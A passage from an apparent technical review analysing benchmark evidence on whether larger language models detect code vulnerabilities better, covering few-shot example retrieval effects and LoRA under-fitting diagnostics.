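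The second study, *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), used files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens from GitHub in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. Qwen2.5 32B, a model from Alibaba, rewrote each file to contain one, three, five or nine flaws from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types. Five models, including Qwen2.5 32B, then had to name all the types present. The table gives the share of planted flaws that four of them named in the C files.

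| Flaws per file | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5 72B named more flaws than the 32B version in all four languages, regardless of the number of flaws. With about 1,000 files in each condition, the gaps in C are far too large to be sampling noise, though the gaps in Python are only 1 to 5 points. This is strong evidence that a larger model in the same family can be better at a security task without security training.

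Pushkar and colleagues rank Llama 3.3 70B first overall. Mistral Small, with about a third as many parameters, came close to it in C and JavaScript, and named more of the flaws in C++ files that contained one, three or five flaws. The two can't be compared in Python because the paper gives Mistral Small exactly the same results for Python as for C, probably through a copying error.

Weaknesses in the benchmark limit what its scores mean. In nearly every condition the models' precision was 0.99 or higher, so they almost never named a flaw type that hadn't been planted. That is surprising for ordinary GitHub code, which may well contain other flaws. The paper reports no scores on the unaltered files, where false alarms would be easiest to see. It acknowledges that the rewriting may have left clues, such as sudden changes of style. It also describes no check that Qwen2.5 32B planted every flaw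 it was asked for, so part of the drop in scores between one flaw and nine may come from flaws that aren't there.

Planted flaws also test a different skill from patch pairs. If someone had planted the mistake in `set_score`, a model would get credit for answering "out-of-bounds write", which it could guess from any function that writes to an array at an index supplied from outside. The fixed version of `set_score` also writes to an array this way, so to get the pair right, the model has to notice that only the fixed version checks for negative numbers.

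### Patch pairs and newer models

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave 61 open models with between 1.5B and 36B parameters the same prompt and the same 1,000 patch pairs in C and C++. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority answer counted.

Their main measure is a net score, the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it gets exactly backwards. Guessing has an expected net score of zero however often the guesser says "vulnerable", whereas its expected pairwise accuracy depends on that rate. For a model that always answers, balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the net score. The 14 older models tested by Steenhoek and colleagues got 16.3% of the SVEN pairs right and 14.0% backwards on average, a net score of 0.02.

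Alibaba's Qwen3 family did better, and its score rose with size up to 14B.

| Qwen3 model | Share of functions flagged | Pairs right | Pairs backwards | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.36 | 0.180 | 0.147 | 0.033 |
| 4B | 0.40 | 0.181 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| 14B | 0.52 | 0.233 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| 30B (3B active) | 0.61 | 0.210 | 0.104 | 0.106 |

The outcome rates imply a 95% interval of about ±0.03 to ±0.04 around each net score. The 4B, 8B and 14B models score clearly higher than the 1.7B model. The rise from 8B to 14B could be noise, and so could the drop to the 30B model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Pairwise accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement from 1.7B to 4B, because the 4B model got no more pairs right but got far fewer backwards.

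A net score of 0.141 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 57%, so even the best of these Qwen3 models is a poor detector. Other families showed no gain, with net scores within 0.01 of zero for Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B, Ministral 3 at 3B, 8B and 14B, and Llama 3 at 3B and 8B. Ministral 3 14B labeled both versions vulnerable in 98.5% of pairs, which gave it a higher F1 (0.67) than Qwen3 14B (0.58).

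One possible reason for the difference is that the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before every answer, while the Gemma, Ministral and Llama models answered without doing so. Size may help only when a model reasons about the code first. But reasoning isn't enough by itself. Two models of 7B and 8B that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs also wrote out their reasoning before nearly every answer, and both had net scores below 0.02.

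*MiST* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, provides a separate measure of the effect of reasoning. On PrimeVul's patch pairs, an untuned Qwen3 8B had a pairwise accuracy of 2.2% when it answered directly and 13.6% when prompted to reason step by step. Qwen3 32B scored 4.7% and 16.4%. Reasoning added more than 11 points at both sizes, while quadrupling the parameters added fewer than three. If the test used all 435 of PrimeVul's test pairs, the 32B model's lead with reasoning is within sampling error.

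Model size still had no clear effect when the models were given background knowledge. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) used 586 patch pairs from the Linux kernel and gave each model descriptions of similar past vulnerabilities and their fixes. Qwen3 had a pairwise accuracy of 0.25 at 4B, 0.22 at 14B and 0.25 at 30B. An older family, Qwen2.5-Coder, scored 0.24 at 3B and 14B and 0.26 at 32B. All these differences are within sampling error.

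At least one model was not guessing at random, although the scores resemble the 0.25 that random guessing would give. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had a balanced accuracy of 59%, so its net score was about 0.18, higher than that of any Qwen3 model in the table above. The pairs and prompts differ, so the gap may not be due to the models. Judging a single function may also be too small a task to show the benefit of a larger model. In *VulnGym* (2026), four Qwen3.5 models searched whole repositories as agents, and only the largest found any of the hardest flaws.

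Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether the models' internal activations held information that their answers didn't reflect. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to pick out the vulnerable version in each pair. It was right in 80.5% of pairs with Qwen3 1.7B and 81.6% with Qwen3 14B. The probes may have relied on superficial differences, because fixes usually add code, and always calling the shorter version vulnerable is right in 87.5% of pairs. When the two versions were nearly equal in length, the probes' median score across all the models was still 78%, but it fell to 55% when the fix had removed code. The probes had probably learned to recognize the kind of code that fixes add, and a 1.7B model represents that about as well as a 14B one.

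## Why examples in the prompt help some models and mislead others

Labelled examples in the prompt mostly made vulnerability detection less accurate in the function-level test of Shu and colleagues, even though they show a model what counts as vulnerable. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 48.3% without examples to 36.2% with them, on a test where guessing scores 50%. Guessing would almost never score as low as 36.2%, which is about 12 standard errors below 50%, so something in the prompts must have led the model towards wrong answers.

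Shu and colleagues suggest only that a few examples may confuse a model. A more specific explanation, inferred from the published numbers, is that the prompt often contained the other version of the function being classified, with the opposite label. This matters for judging the effect of model size because the only function-level gain from 8B to 70B that exceeded the margin for noise came from few-shot prompts.

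### How a search picks the examples

Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The text-matching method that Shu and colleagues used to choose the examples is BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. BM25 treats the test function as a query and scores every training function by the words the two have in common. Each shared word adds this amount to a training function's score:

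IDF × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*/*A*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the training function, *L* is that function's length, *A* is the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. IDF (inverse document frequency) is high for words that few functions contain, so a shared `set_score` counts far more than a shared `if`. The formula measures overlap in wording, not whether two functions are equally safe.

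The prompt includes the three top-scoring functions with their labels and an instruction to base the answer on them. Suppose the model must judge the fixed version of `set_score`, and the old version is in the training data. The two differ only by the added check for negative numbers, so BM25 will almost certainly rank the old version first. The old version then appears in the prompt labeled 1, for vulnerable.

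A model that copies the example's label gets the answer wrong. A model that ignores the examples performs as it would without them. The examples help only if the model compares the two versions, detects the extra check and gives the new function the opposite label.

### What larger models do with examples

The best-known evidence on size and in-context learning comes from outside security. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as positive film reviews marked negative. The largest models tended to follow the flipped labels, so their accuracy on the true labels fell below chance. Small models mostly labeled by the ordinary meaning of the words. Models with general instruction tuning were less likely to follow flipped labels than models without it.

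We can't predict from this result whether larger models will do better or worse with retrieved code. Using examples more readily could make a large model copy a misleading label more often, but it could also help the model compare two versions of a function. The film-review prompts also contained a consistent rule that a model could find, while the retrieved functions have correct labels and may share no rule.

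Small models can also mistake an example in the prompt for the code they have to judge. The larger models that Steenhoek and colleagues tested avoided this error but were no better at finding vulnerabilities.

### Accuracy below chance

The next table compares the untuned models that Shu and colleagues tested, with and without examples in the prompt. The last two columns give the share of vulnerable functions and the share of fixed functions that each model flagged when it had examples.

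| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, with examples | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.4827 | 0.3618 | 44% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.5005 | 0.3870 | 53% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5005 | 0.4299 | 53% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4956 | 0.4659 | 68% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.4877 | 0.4763 | 63% | 67% |
| Code Llama 70B | 0.5089 | 0.4931 | 61% | 63% |
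| GPT-4o | 0.4985 | 0.5035 | 43% | 43% |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 72% of the fixed functions as vulnerable, but only 44% of the vulnerable ones. Its answers were therefore negatively correlated with the correct labels, whereas random guessing would have moved its accuracy towards 50%.

The random split put about 80% of the dataset's functions in the training set. If Shu and colleagues split individual functions rather than patch pairs, the other version of a test function would be in the training set about 80% of the time. They removed exact duplicates, but this would not remove the other version, because the two versions differ.

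A simple model shows how much copying the scores would require. Assume that BM25 always finds the twin when it is in the training set, that the model copies the twin's label with probability *c*, and that otherwise it guesses. Every copied label is wrong, and half the guesses are right:

accuracy = 0.5(1 − 0.8*c*)

An accuracy of 0.3618 implies a *c* of about 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.28 for DeepSeek-Coder, 0.18 for Llama 3 8B, 0.09 for Llama 3 70B and almost zero for GPT-4o. If a model copied every time (*c* = 1), its accuracy would be 0.10.

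These figures depend on how the model copies labels. It might follow the majority of the three labels instead of copying the label of the closest function. If the other two labels are random, the majority matches the twin's label 75% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo would have to follow the majority in about 69% of cases to score 0.3618. Either way, the published result doesn't require the twin to mislead the model every time.

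If this explanation is right, Llama 3 70B beat the 8B version by 3.6 points because it copied misleading labels less often, not because it was better at recognizing vulnerable code. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model copies. DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama 7B have almost the same number of parameters, but DeepSeek-Coder lost 11 points when given examples and Code Llama 7B lost one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Shu and colleagues list among models with over 100 billion parameters, lost the most.

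The same explanation weakens the best evidence for the under-fitting claim, which is that tuning improved few-shot performance more in the small models than in the large ones. The small models started further below chance, perhaps because they copied more labels, so they gained more when tuning brought every model close to 50%.

### Evidence for and against the twin explanation

The dataset for the line-level task contains only vulnerable functions, so no example can be a near-identical patched function with the opposite label. In this task, examples raised the F1 of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model they hurt most at function level, from 0.28 to 0.51. They raised GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.61. If similar functions tend to have similar vulnerable lines, copying from the nearest example is a good strategy here.

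The second function-level test by Shu and colleagues is another check, because its clean functions never went through a security fix and so have no vulnerable twin. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo had an MCC of −0.28 on the original test and 0.08 on the second. DeepSeek-Coder had −0.24 and −0.06, and Llama 3 8B had −0.14 and 0.03.

Part of that change could be because the never-fixed functions were easier to recognize as clean. GPT-3.5-Turbo's flag rates help separate the two effects. Without examples, it flagged 65% of the fixed functions and 50% of the never-fixed ones, a gap of 15 points. With examples, it flagged 72% and 34%, a gap of 38 points. One would expect the gap to widen if the prompts for fixed functions often contained a twin marked vulnerable, but this isn't proof, since the two tests may have drawn their examples from different collections.

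The class counts give a reason to doubt the twin explanation. About 50.2% of the training functions appear to be vulnerable, compared with 50.3% of the test functions. If the researchers had split individual functions at random without regard to their labels, these percentages would typically differ by about one percentage point. Such a close match could mean that they kept pairs together, in which case the twin explanation fails. It could also mean that they balanced the labels during the split, which is common practice and would still separate many twins.

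If the pairs did stay together, some other source of misleading labels would have to explain the low scores. For example, developers may have fixed some functions twice. The dataset could then label the version after the first fix as clean and a nearly identical version, just before the second fix, as vulnerable. Such cases would have to be very common to lower accuracy by 12 points.

### GPT-4o after tuning

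Tuned GPT-4o was the only model to gain a lot from examples at function level. Its accuracy rose from 58.7% without them to 72.0% with them, the best result in the study. Twins could also explain this gain, because a model that reverses the twin's label is always right.

Suppose the tuned model reverses the label with probability *r* and otherwise does as well as it did without examples. Its accuracy is then 0.8*r* + (1 − 0.8*r*) × 0.5874, so a score of 0.7196 implies an *r* of about 0.40. Reversing the label every time would have given an accuracy of about 92%.

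One objection to this account is that the tuning prompts contained no examples, so GPT-4o never practised reversing a label. But it did train on thousands of functions from before and after fixes, and may have learned what fixes usually look like. With both versions in view, it could then work out which one had the fix, which is much easier than judging a function alone. In the patch pairs of Cichoń and Dmitruk, length alone is often enough to tell which version came first.

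The other tuned models didn't show the same ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 54.5% without examples to 50.0% with them, and no tuned open model rose clearly above chance. GPT-4o may be better at comparing code, but OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so comparing them can't show how much parameter count matters.

GPT-4o's gain was even larger on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, from 54.8% to 78.7%. Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model isn't relying on memorised code. It may also count against the twin explanation, but that depends on where the examples came from, which the paper doesn't make clear. If they came from the original training data, which end in 2023, they shouldn't include twins of functions from later fixes, and the gain would need another cause. Examples from the newer data could have included twins.

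The line-level scores suggest the second possibility. Examples added 24 points to GPT-4o's function-level score on the newer code but barely helped it find vulnerable lines. Twins would explain this gap because they would help only at function level, but it is hard to see why older, unrelated functions would produce it.

The test with never-fixed functions is less informative about GPT-4o. After tuning, examples raised its MCC only from 0.26 to 0.28, which seems to fit a gain that depends on twins. But they also raised the share of functions it flagged from about 1% to 17% and its recall from 8% to 41%, so they clearly changed its behavior even without twins.

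If twins do explain the 72%, that score overstates what the model could do in practice, because a security team looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have the fixed version of the function to put in the prompt. The 58.7% score without examples would be the better estimate. The task would still be learnable, since CodeT5P also beat chance without examples.

### Tests that would settle it

The easiest test is to look up each test function's twin in the split files and, if the twins are in the training set, sort the existing answers by whether the prompt contained the function's twin. Under the simple copying model, GPT-3.5-Turbo should score about 33% on functions with a twin in the prompt and 50% on the rest. With roughly 400 functions in the second group, a gap that large would be easy to see.

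A second experiment would remove every twin from the pool of examples and rerun the models. GPT-3.5-Turbo should return to roughly 50%, and tuned GPT-4o should fall to about 59%. If GPT-4o stayed near 72%, its gain would have to come from something other than the twins.

Researchers could also keep the twins but flip their labels in the prompt. A model that copies the label should then improve, and GPT-3.5-Turbo should reach about 64%. If tuned GPT-4o only reverses the label, it should drop to about 40%. A smaller drop would suggest that it is comparing the code and relying less on the label. Running this test on 8B and 70B versions of the same model would show how size affects copying.

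### Fixed examples and recent vulnerabilities

Examples can do harm even when the prompt doesn't include the tested function's twin. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public after April 2025. Their test contains 263 patch pairs and thousands of other functions from the same files. They gave every model the same few examples, taken from complete pairs that they removed from the test.

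The table shows each score without and with examples. The pair counts are calculated from the published percentages. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | F1 | Vulnerabilities detected | Patch pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 24B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 20% → 46% | 11 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 32B | 3.7% → 3.0% | 9% → 7.5% | 8 → 7 |
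| Qwen3 30B | 3B | 3.1% → 0.8% | 5% → 1% | 3 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 2.4B | 4.3% → 3.6% | 34% → 7.5% | 15 → 4 |

Lu and Lagaisse count a vulnerability as detected if the model flags at least one of the functions involved, so a model can raise its detection rate by flagging more code. With examples, Mistral Small more than doubled its detection rate, but only about 3% of its flags were correct, and its four extra pairs could easily be due to chance. Its F1 of 5.4% is not far above the 3.9% it would get by flagging every function. The examples seem to have changed how readily the models flagged code more than they improved their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

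Examples hurt the two models with about 3 billion active parameters the most, while the 32B model lost little and the 24B model gained. Models may need a certain amount of computation per token to use examples well, but four models from three developers are too few to show that, and their designs and training differ. Some of the loss also came from answers that didn't follow the required format, which Lu and Lagaisse counted as wrong. Without those answers, examples still lowered F1 from 5.5% to 3.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 3.2% to 1.5% for Qwen3.

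Choosing examples is a research problem in itself, which Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) address in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. One idea is to include both the vulnerable and patched versions of another function in the prompt, to show how small a security fix can be. Steenhoek and colleagues tried this, and it slightly improved the best score of 8 of their 14 models.

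### Descriptions in place of labels

Vul-RAG, which Kaniewski and colleagues replicated with open models, gives the model no labels to copy. It asks the model to describe what a function does, then searches a collection of past vulnerabilities for code with a similar purpose. For each entry, the model checks whether the function has the flaw described and whether it already contains the fix. The model checks up to three entries and calls the function clean if it finds no vulnerability.

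The split kept patch pairs together and put 2,317 of them in the collection, so the other function in a test function's pair could not appear among the entries. The replication did not show the far-below-chance accuracy seen with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it did not show a large gain either. Its best pairwise accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

As in the Qwen families, size made little difference among the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason. They scored 0.29 at 8B, 0.27 at 14B and 0.29 at 32B. With 586 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about ±0.04. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion parameters, scored only 0.22, though it ran out of memory on 21 pairs.

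Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was the exception among the smaller models, scoring 0.08 because it labeled most functions clean. The 3B version did much better, so the low score isn't a sign that 7 billion parameters are too few.

Reasoning models scored highest but used more computation. QwQ 32B had a pairwise accuracy of 0.29 with a median output of 1,385 tokens, compared with 0.26 and 540 tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Most of QwQ 32B's advantage came from the first description it read, and later descriptions added little.

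The replication may understate the effect of size, because Kaniewski and colleagues left out models that often failed to give their answer in the required form. If small models failed more often, the small models that remained were unusually good at following instructions. The comparison would then leave out a practical advantage of larger models, even if they are no better at judging the code.

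## What under-fitting would mean when a large model is tuned with LoRA

A model with more trainable weights is normally less likely to under-fit, because it has more ways to match its training examples. Shu and colleagues suggested that tuning can leave a model under-fitted because it has too many parameters. Under-fitting is possible with LoRA, which freezes nearly all of those parameters, but it needs a specific cause. The adapter could be too small, the training procedure could fail, or the labels could be impossible to fit. Each cause would show up differently in the training records.

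### How LoRA changes a model

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose a matrix *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns and turns *d* inputs into *k* outputs. Full fine-tuning adjusts all *d* × *k* weights. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + (α/*r*)*AB*

*A*, which has *d* rows and *r* columns, reduces the *d* inputs to *r* numbers. *B*, which has *r* rows and *k* columns, expands these into a correction to the *k* outputs, and the constant α scales the correction. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together have *r*(*d* + *k*) weights. The rank *r* is usually small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

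Training usually starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the correction starts at zero and the model behaves as it did before. Together, the added matrices form an adapter. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that the method could cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and still match or beat full fine-tuning.

Early users of LoRA adapted only the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. The next table shows the size of such an adapter at rank 8. It is an illustration, because Shu and colleagues don't report which rank or matrices they used.

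| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| Query matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 × 8,192 |
| Value matrix | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,192 × 1,024 |
| Trainable weights per layer | 106,496 | 204,800 |
| Trainable weights in total | 3.4 million | 16.4 million |
| Share of the model | 0.042% | 0.023% |

The larger model has almost five times as many trainable weights, but they are a smaller share of the whole because an adapter grows with *d* + *k*, while the matrix it corrects grows with *d* × *k*. If fit depends on the number of trainable weights, the 70B model should fit the training data more easily. Shu and colleagues' claim would make more sense if fit depended on the share.

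### Too little room in the adapter

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the 16,126 labels in the function-level training set carry at most 16,126 bits. An adapter with millions of weights should be able to store that much.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much an adapter can store by training adapters on random sequences of tokens. Nobody can predict a random sequence from general knowledge, so any improvement in prediction must come from memory. On a tiny model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, an adapter on the attention matrices alone stored 0.53 bits per weight. Even at that rate, the 8B adapter in the table could hold about 1.8 million bits, more than 100 times what the labels contain, and the 70B adapter could hold about 8.7 million. These are rough extrapolations from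 much smaller models, but the margin is wide enough to allow for a large error.

The calculation assumes that the model is trained only to predict the answer. If it is also trained to predict the instruction and the code, it has far more to learn. The function-level training set has about 3.4 million tokens, and *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that such data usually contain about one bit per token. About 3.4 million bits could be too much for the 8B adapter, but the 70B adapter would still have room. At equal rank, a shortage of capacity should therefore hurt the smaller model first.

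A model under-fits when it fails on its training examples, so memorising their labels is enough to avoid under-fitting, even though learning a rule that works on new code may require a larger change to the model than memorising does.

### Too little or unstable optimisation

An adapter with enough capacity can still learn nothing if training doesn't find good values for its weights. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves those weights. If it is too low, training ends before the adapter has changed much, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and the model may get worse. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the adapter that stored 0.53 bits per weight at a learning rate of 0.001 stored nothing at 0.003. That failure could easily be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

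The number of training steps also matters. It depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update. One pass through 16,126 functions takes 252 steps with batches of 64 but only 32 with batches of 512. LoRA also starts slowly, because changes to *A* have almost no effect while *B* is near zero. Thinking Machines found some evidence that short runs need a higher learning rate for this reason. They also found that large batches can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank doesn't fix this.

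Scoring the model on the whole prompt can weaken training in another way. The average training example has about 213 tokens, and only one is the answer digit, so most of each update would train the model to predict ordinary code better.

### Labels the model cannot fit

The usual loss for one answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that can't distinguish the two versions in a patch pair does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, which makes the loss 0.693. More training can't lower the loss below that until the model finds some difference between the versions.

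Wrong labels also set a floor on the average loss. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a model that has learned the true rule but has not memorised any of the exceptions cannot get its average loss below 0.325. With 20% wrong, the floor is 0.500. A model can get below this by memorising individual functions, but that doesn't help it with new code.

The loss can therefore fall without the model learning to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. Before tuning, a model may give some probability to words other than 0 and 1, so its loss starts well above 0.693. It can drop quickly to that level just by learning the answer format and the share of vulnerable functions. The open models that Shu and colleagues tuned flagged roughly half of the functions, with close to chance accuracy, as one would expect if training stopped at that level.

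### Telling the causes apart

The table shows the typical pattern for each cause on a balanced yes-or-no task, with over-fitting for comparison. Validation loss is the loss on functions held back from training.

| Cause | Training loss | Validation loss | Test accuracy | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter too small | Falls, then levels off too high | Also levels off | Often above chance, but limited | Higher rank or more adapted matrices |
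| Poor optimisation | Stays near 0.69, is still falling at the end, or jumps | Similar to training loss | Near chance if little was learned | Different learning rate, more steps or smaller batches |
| Noisy or contradictory labels | Levels off, then may fall through memorising | Levels off, then may rise | Limited, or near chance | Better labels or more context |
| Over-fitting | Falls close to zero | Rises after an early low | Poor despite a good fit | Fewer passes or more data |

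Poor optimisation and contradictory labels can both hold the training loss near 0.69, so a single loss curve may not distinguish them, but changing the learning rate or the labels would. Test scores are even less informative, since an accuracy of 50% is compatible with every row of the table. Shu and colleagues report only test scores for their tuned 70B models.

Tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on programming questions and then tested it on common-sense and science questions. It averaged 50.9% after LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage isn't only a result of learning less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than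 full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced earlier abilities.

A model that forgets in this way may still have fitted its new task well. Forgetting might explain why Code Llama 7B was worse after tuning at finding vulnerable lines with few-shot prompts. None of its tuning prompts contained examples, so it may have lost some of its ability to use them. Testing it on unrelated few-shot tasks before and after tuning would show whether it had.

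### Larger models usually fit better

Studies of other tasks give little reason to expect large models to under-fit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters for translation and summarisation. Their results broadly followed this formula:

loss = *A*/(*X*^α × *D*^β) + *E*

Here *X* is the model's size and *D* is the number of tuning examples. The researchers fitted the other values to the data. *A* and α are not the LoRA quantities above. Because the two factors multiply, a larger model and more examples each reduce the loss above the floor *E*. With LoRA, increasing the model's size helped more than increasing the number of examples by the same factor, and the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning narrowed as models grew.

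Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the LoRA rank barely helped, but they varied it only on their 1B model. The formula predicted some LoRA results at 16B poorly, which they attribute to having too few model sizes and to unstable pretraining of one 16B model. The evidence is therefore weakest at the largest size.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the rank at 16 across five sizes of Qwen2.5, so the adapter became a smaller share of the model as size increased. Validation loss still scaled as model size to the power −0.25, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 44%. On one test set unlike the training data, the exponent was −0.151, and the same increase reduced loss by about 29%.

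The most thorough follow-up is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the AI company Baseten. They tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models between 0.6B and 32B on four business datasets, with 5,000 examples from each, and tried five learning rates and four batch sizes for LoRA. On every dataset and in both families, the best loss fell as models got larger. The trend largely continued in mixture-of-experts models with up to 235B parameters, which they tested with fewer runs.

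LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, and rank 32 was almost as good. These results make it hard to attribute under-fitting to model size alone. But O'Neill and colleagues chose data in which an evaluator had approved every answer, so their results can't show how wrong or contradictory labels affect large models.

A LoRA adapter can be too small for the amount there is to learn. Biderman and colleagues trained on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. After four passes over the data, their LoRA models solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. They tested only one model size and left its effect to future work.

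The adapter's placement also matters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning if the adapter covered all layers and had enough capacity for the data. Covering the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights, mattered most. An attention-only adapter did worse than a feed-forward one with about the same number of trainable weights. The query-and-value adapter in the example above is therefore a weak choice, even though it has more than enough capacity for the labels.

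In classification, LoRA usually seems to perform only slightly worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA averaged about two points lower across more than 100 tasks on a small model. A gap of that size would not explain why the open models stayed at chance while CodeT5P reached 60.4% on the same functions.

### Whether one learning rate suits every size

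Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with the best rates near 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues used short runs and lowered the learning rate over time, while Thinking Machines kept it constant, which may explain some of the difference. At either ratio, a researcher who reused a rate meant for full fine-tuning would train the adapter far too slowly, whatever the model's size.

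The best learning rate for LoRA may not change much with model size. O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well for models from 0.6B to 32B parameters. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that the best rate falls in inverse proportion to either a layer's width or the square root of its width, depending on how training initialises and scales the matrices. Llama 3 70B is twice as wide as the 8B version, so its best rate would be about 30% to 50% lower. A mismatch that small would usually have little effect on the results.

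The danger is greater near the highest learning rate a model can tolerate. O'Neill and colleagues found that larger models became unstable first at a rate of 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest Llama model in their test, did not improve on its untuned version in any of the 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. If a study used the same slightly too high rate for every model, the larger ones could fail while the smaller ones learned, and the result would look like under-fitting caused by size.

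Under-fitting is the most plausible way for Shu and colleagues' claim to be true in some form, but it doesn't match their results well, because their tuned 7B and 8B models also performed at chance.

A similar mistake has produced a false pattern in research on LoRA rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) revisited experiments in which models pick up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from another model's outputs. With the same learning rate for all ranks, the trait seemed to transfer best at middle ranks. But the lowest ranks needed a much higher learning rate, and with it they showed the strongest transfer.

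### A procedure for diagnosing under-fitting

The easiest step is to log the training and validation loss for each model size, computed only on the digit that gives the answer. Averaging over the whole prompt would hide changes in that loss, because the digit is only about one token in 213. Even averaging over just the digit and the end-of-answer marker would lower the reported loss for guessing from 0.69 to about 0.35. The log should also include training accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

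Researchers can then check whether each model can memorise a small subset, such as 50 complete patch pairs. After enough passes, it should get all 100 labels right with a loss near zero. If the 70B model can't do this, the likely cause is a bad setting or a bug, such as cutting off the code before the changed line. The subset should contain both versions of each function, because otherwise the model could succeed without learning the small changes that distinguish them.

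If that works, the subset can grow to 1,000 functions and then to the full training set. An adapter with too little capacity will memorise small subsets but fail on larger ones. For example, Tan and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5 0.5B stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences but only 54% of the information in 3,200. A higher rank should let the adapter memorise a larger subset before it fails.

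Training a copy of the model on randomly shuffled labels gives a useful comparison. If the model fits the real labels no faster than the copy fits the shuffled ones, it is probably memorising individual functions rather than learning a pattern. If it fits the real labels faster but does no better than chance on new code, the pattern it learned may be specific to the training set.

The next step is to sweep learning rate and rank at each model size. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) advises tuning the learning rate first and again after any increase in rank, because higher ranks generally need lower rates. A reasonable grid would have five rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and ranks of 8, 64 and 256, with adapters on all layers and a moderate batch size. For a 70B model, one pass through the 3.4 million training tokens would take roughly two A800 processor-hours, so 15 one-pass runs would take about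 30. Holding the model in memory would require several processors, which would divide those hours among them.

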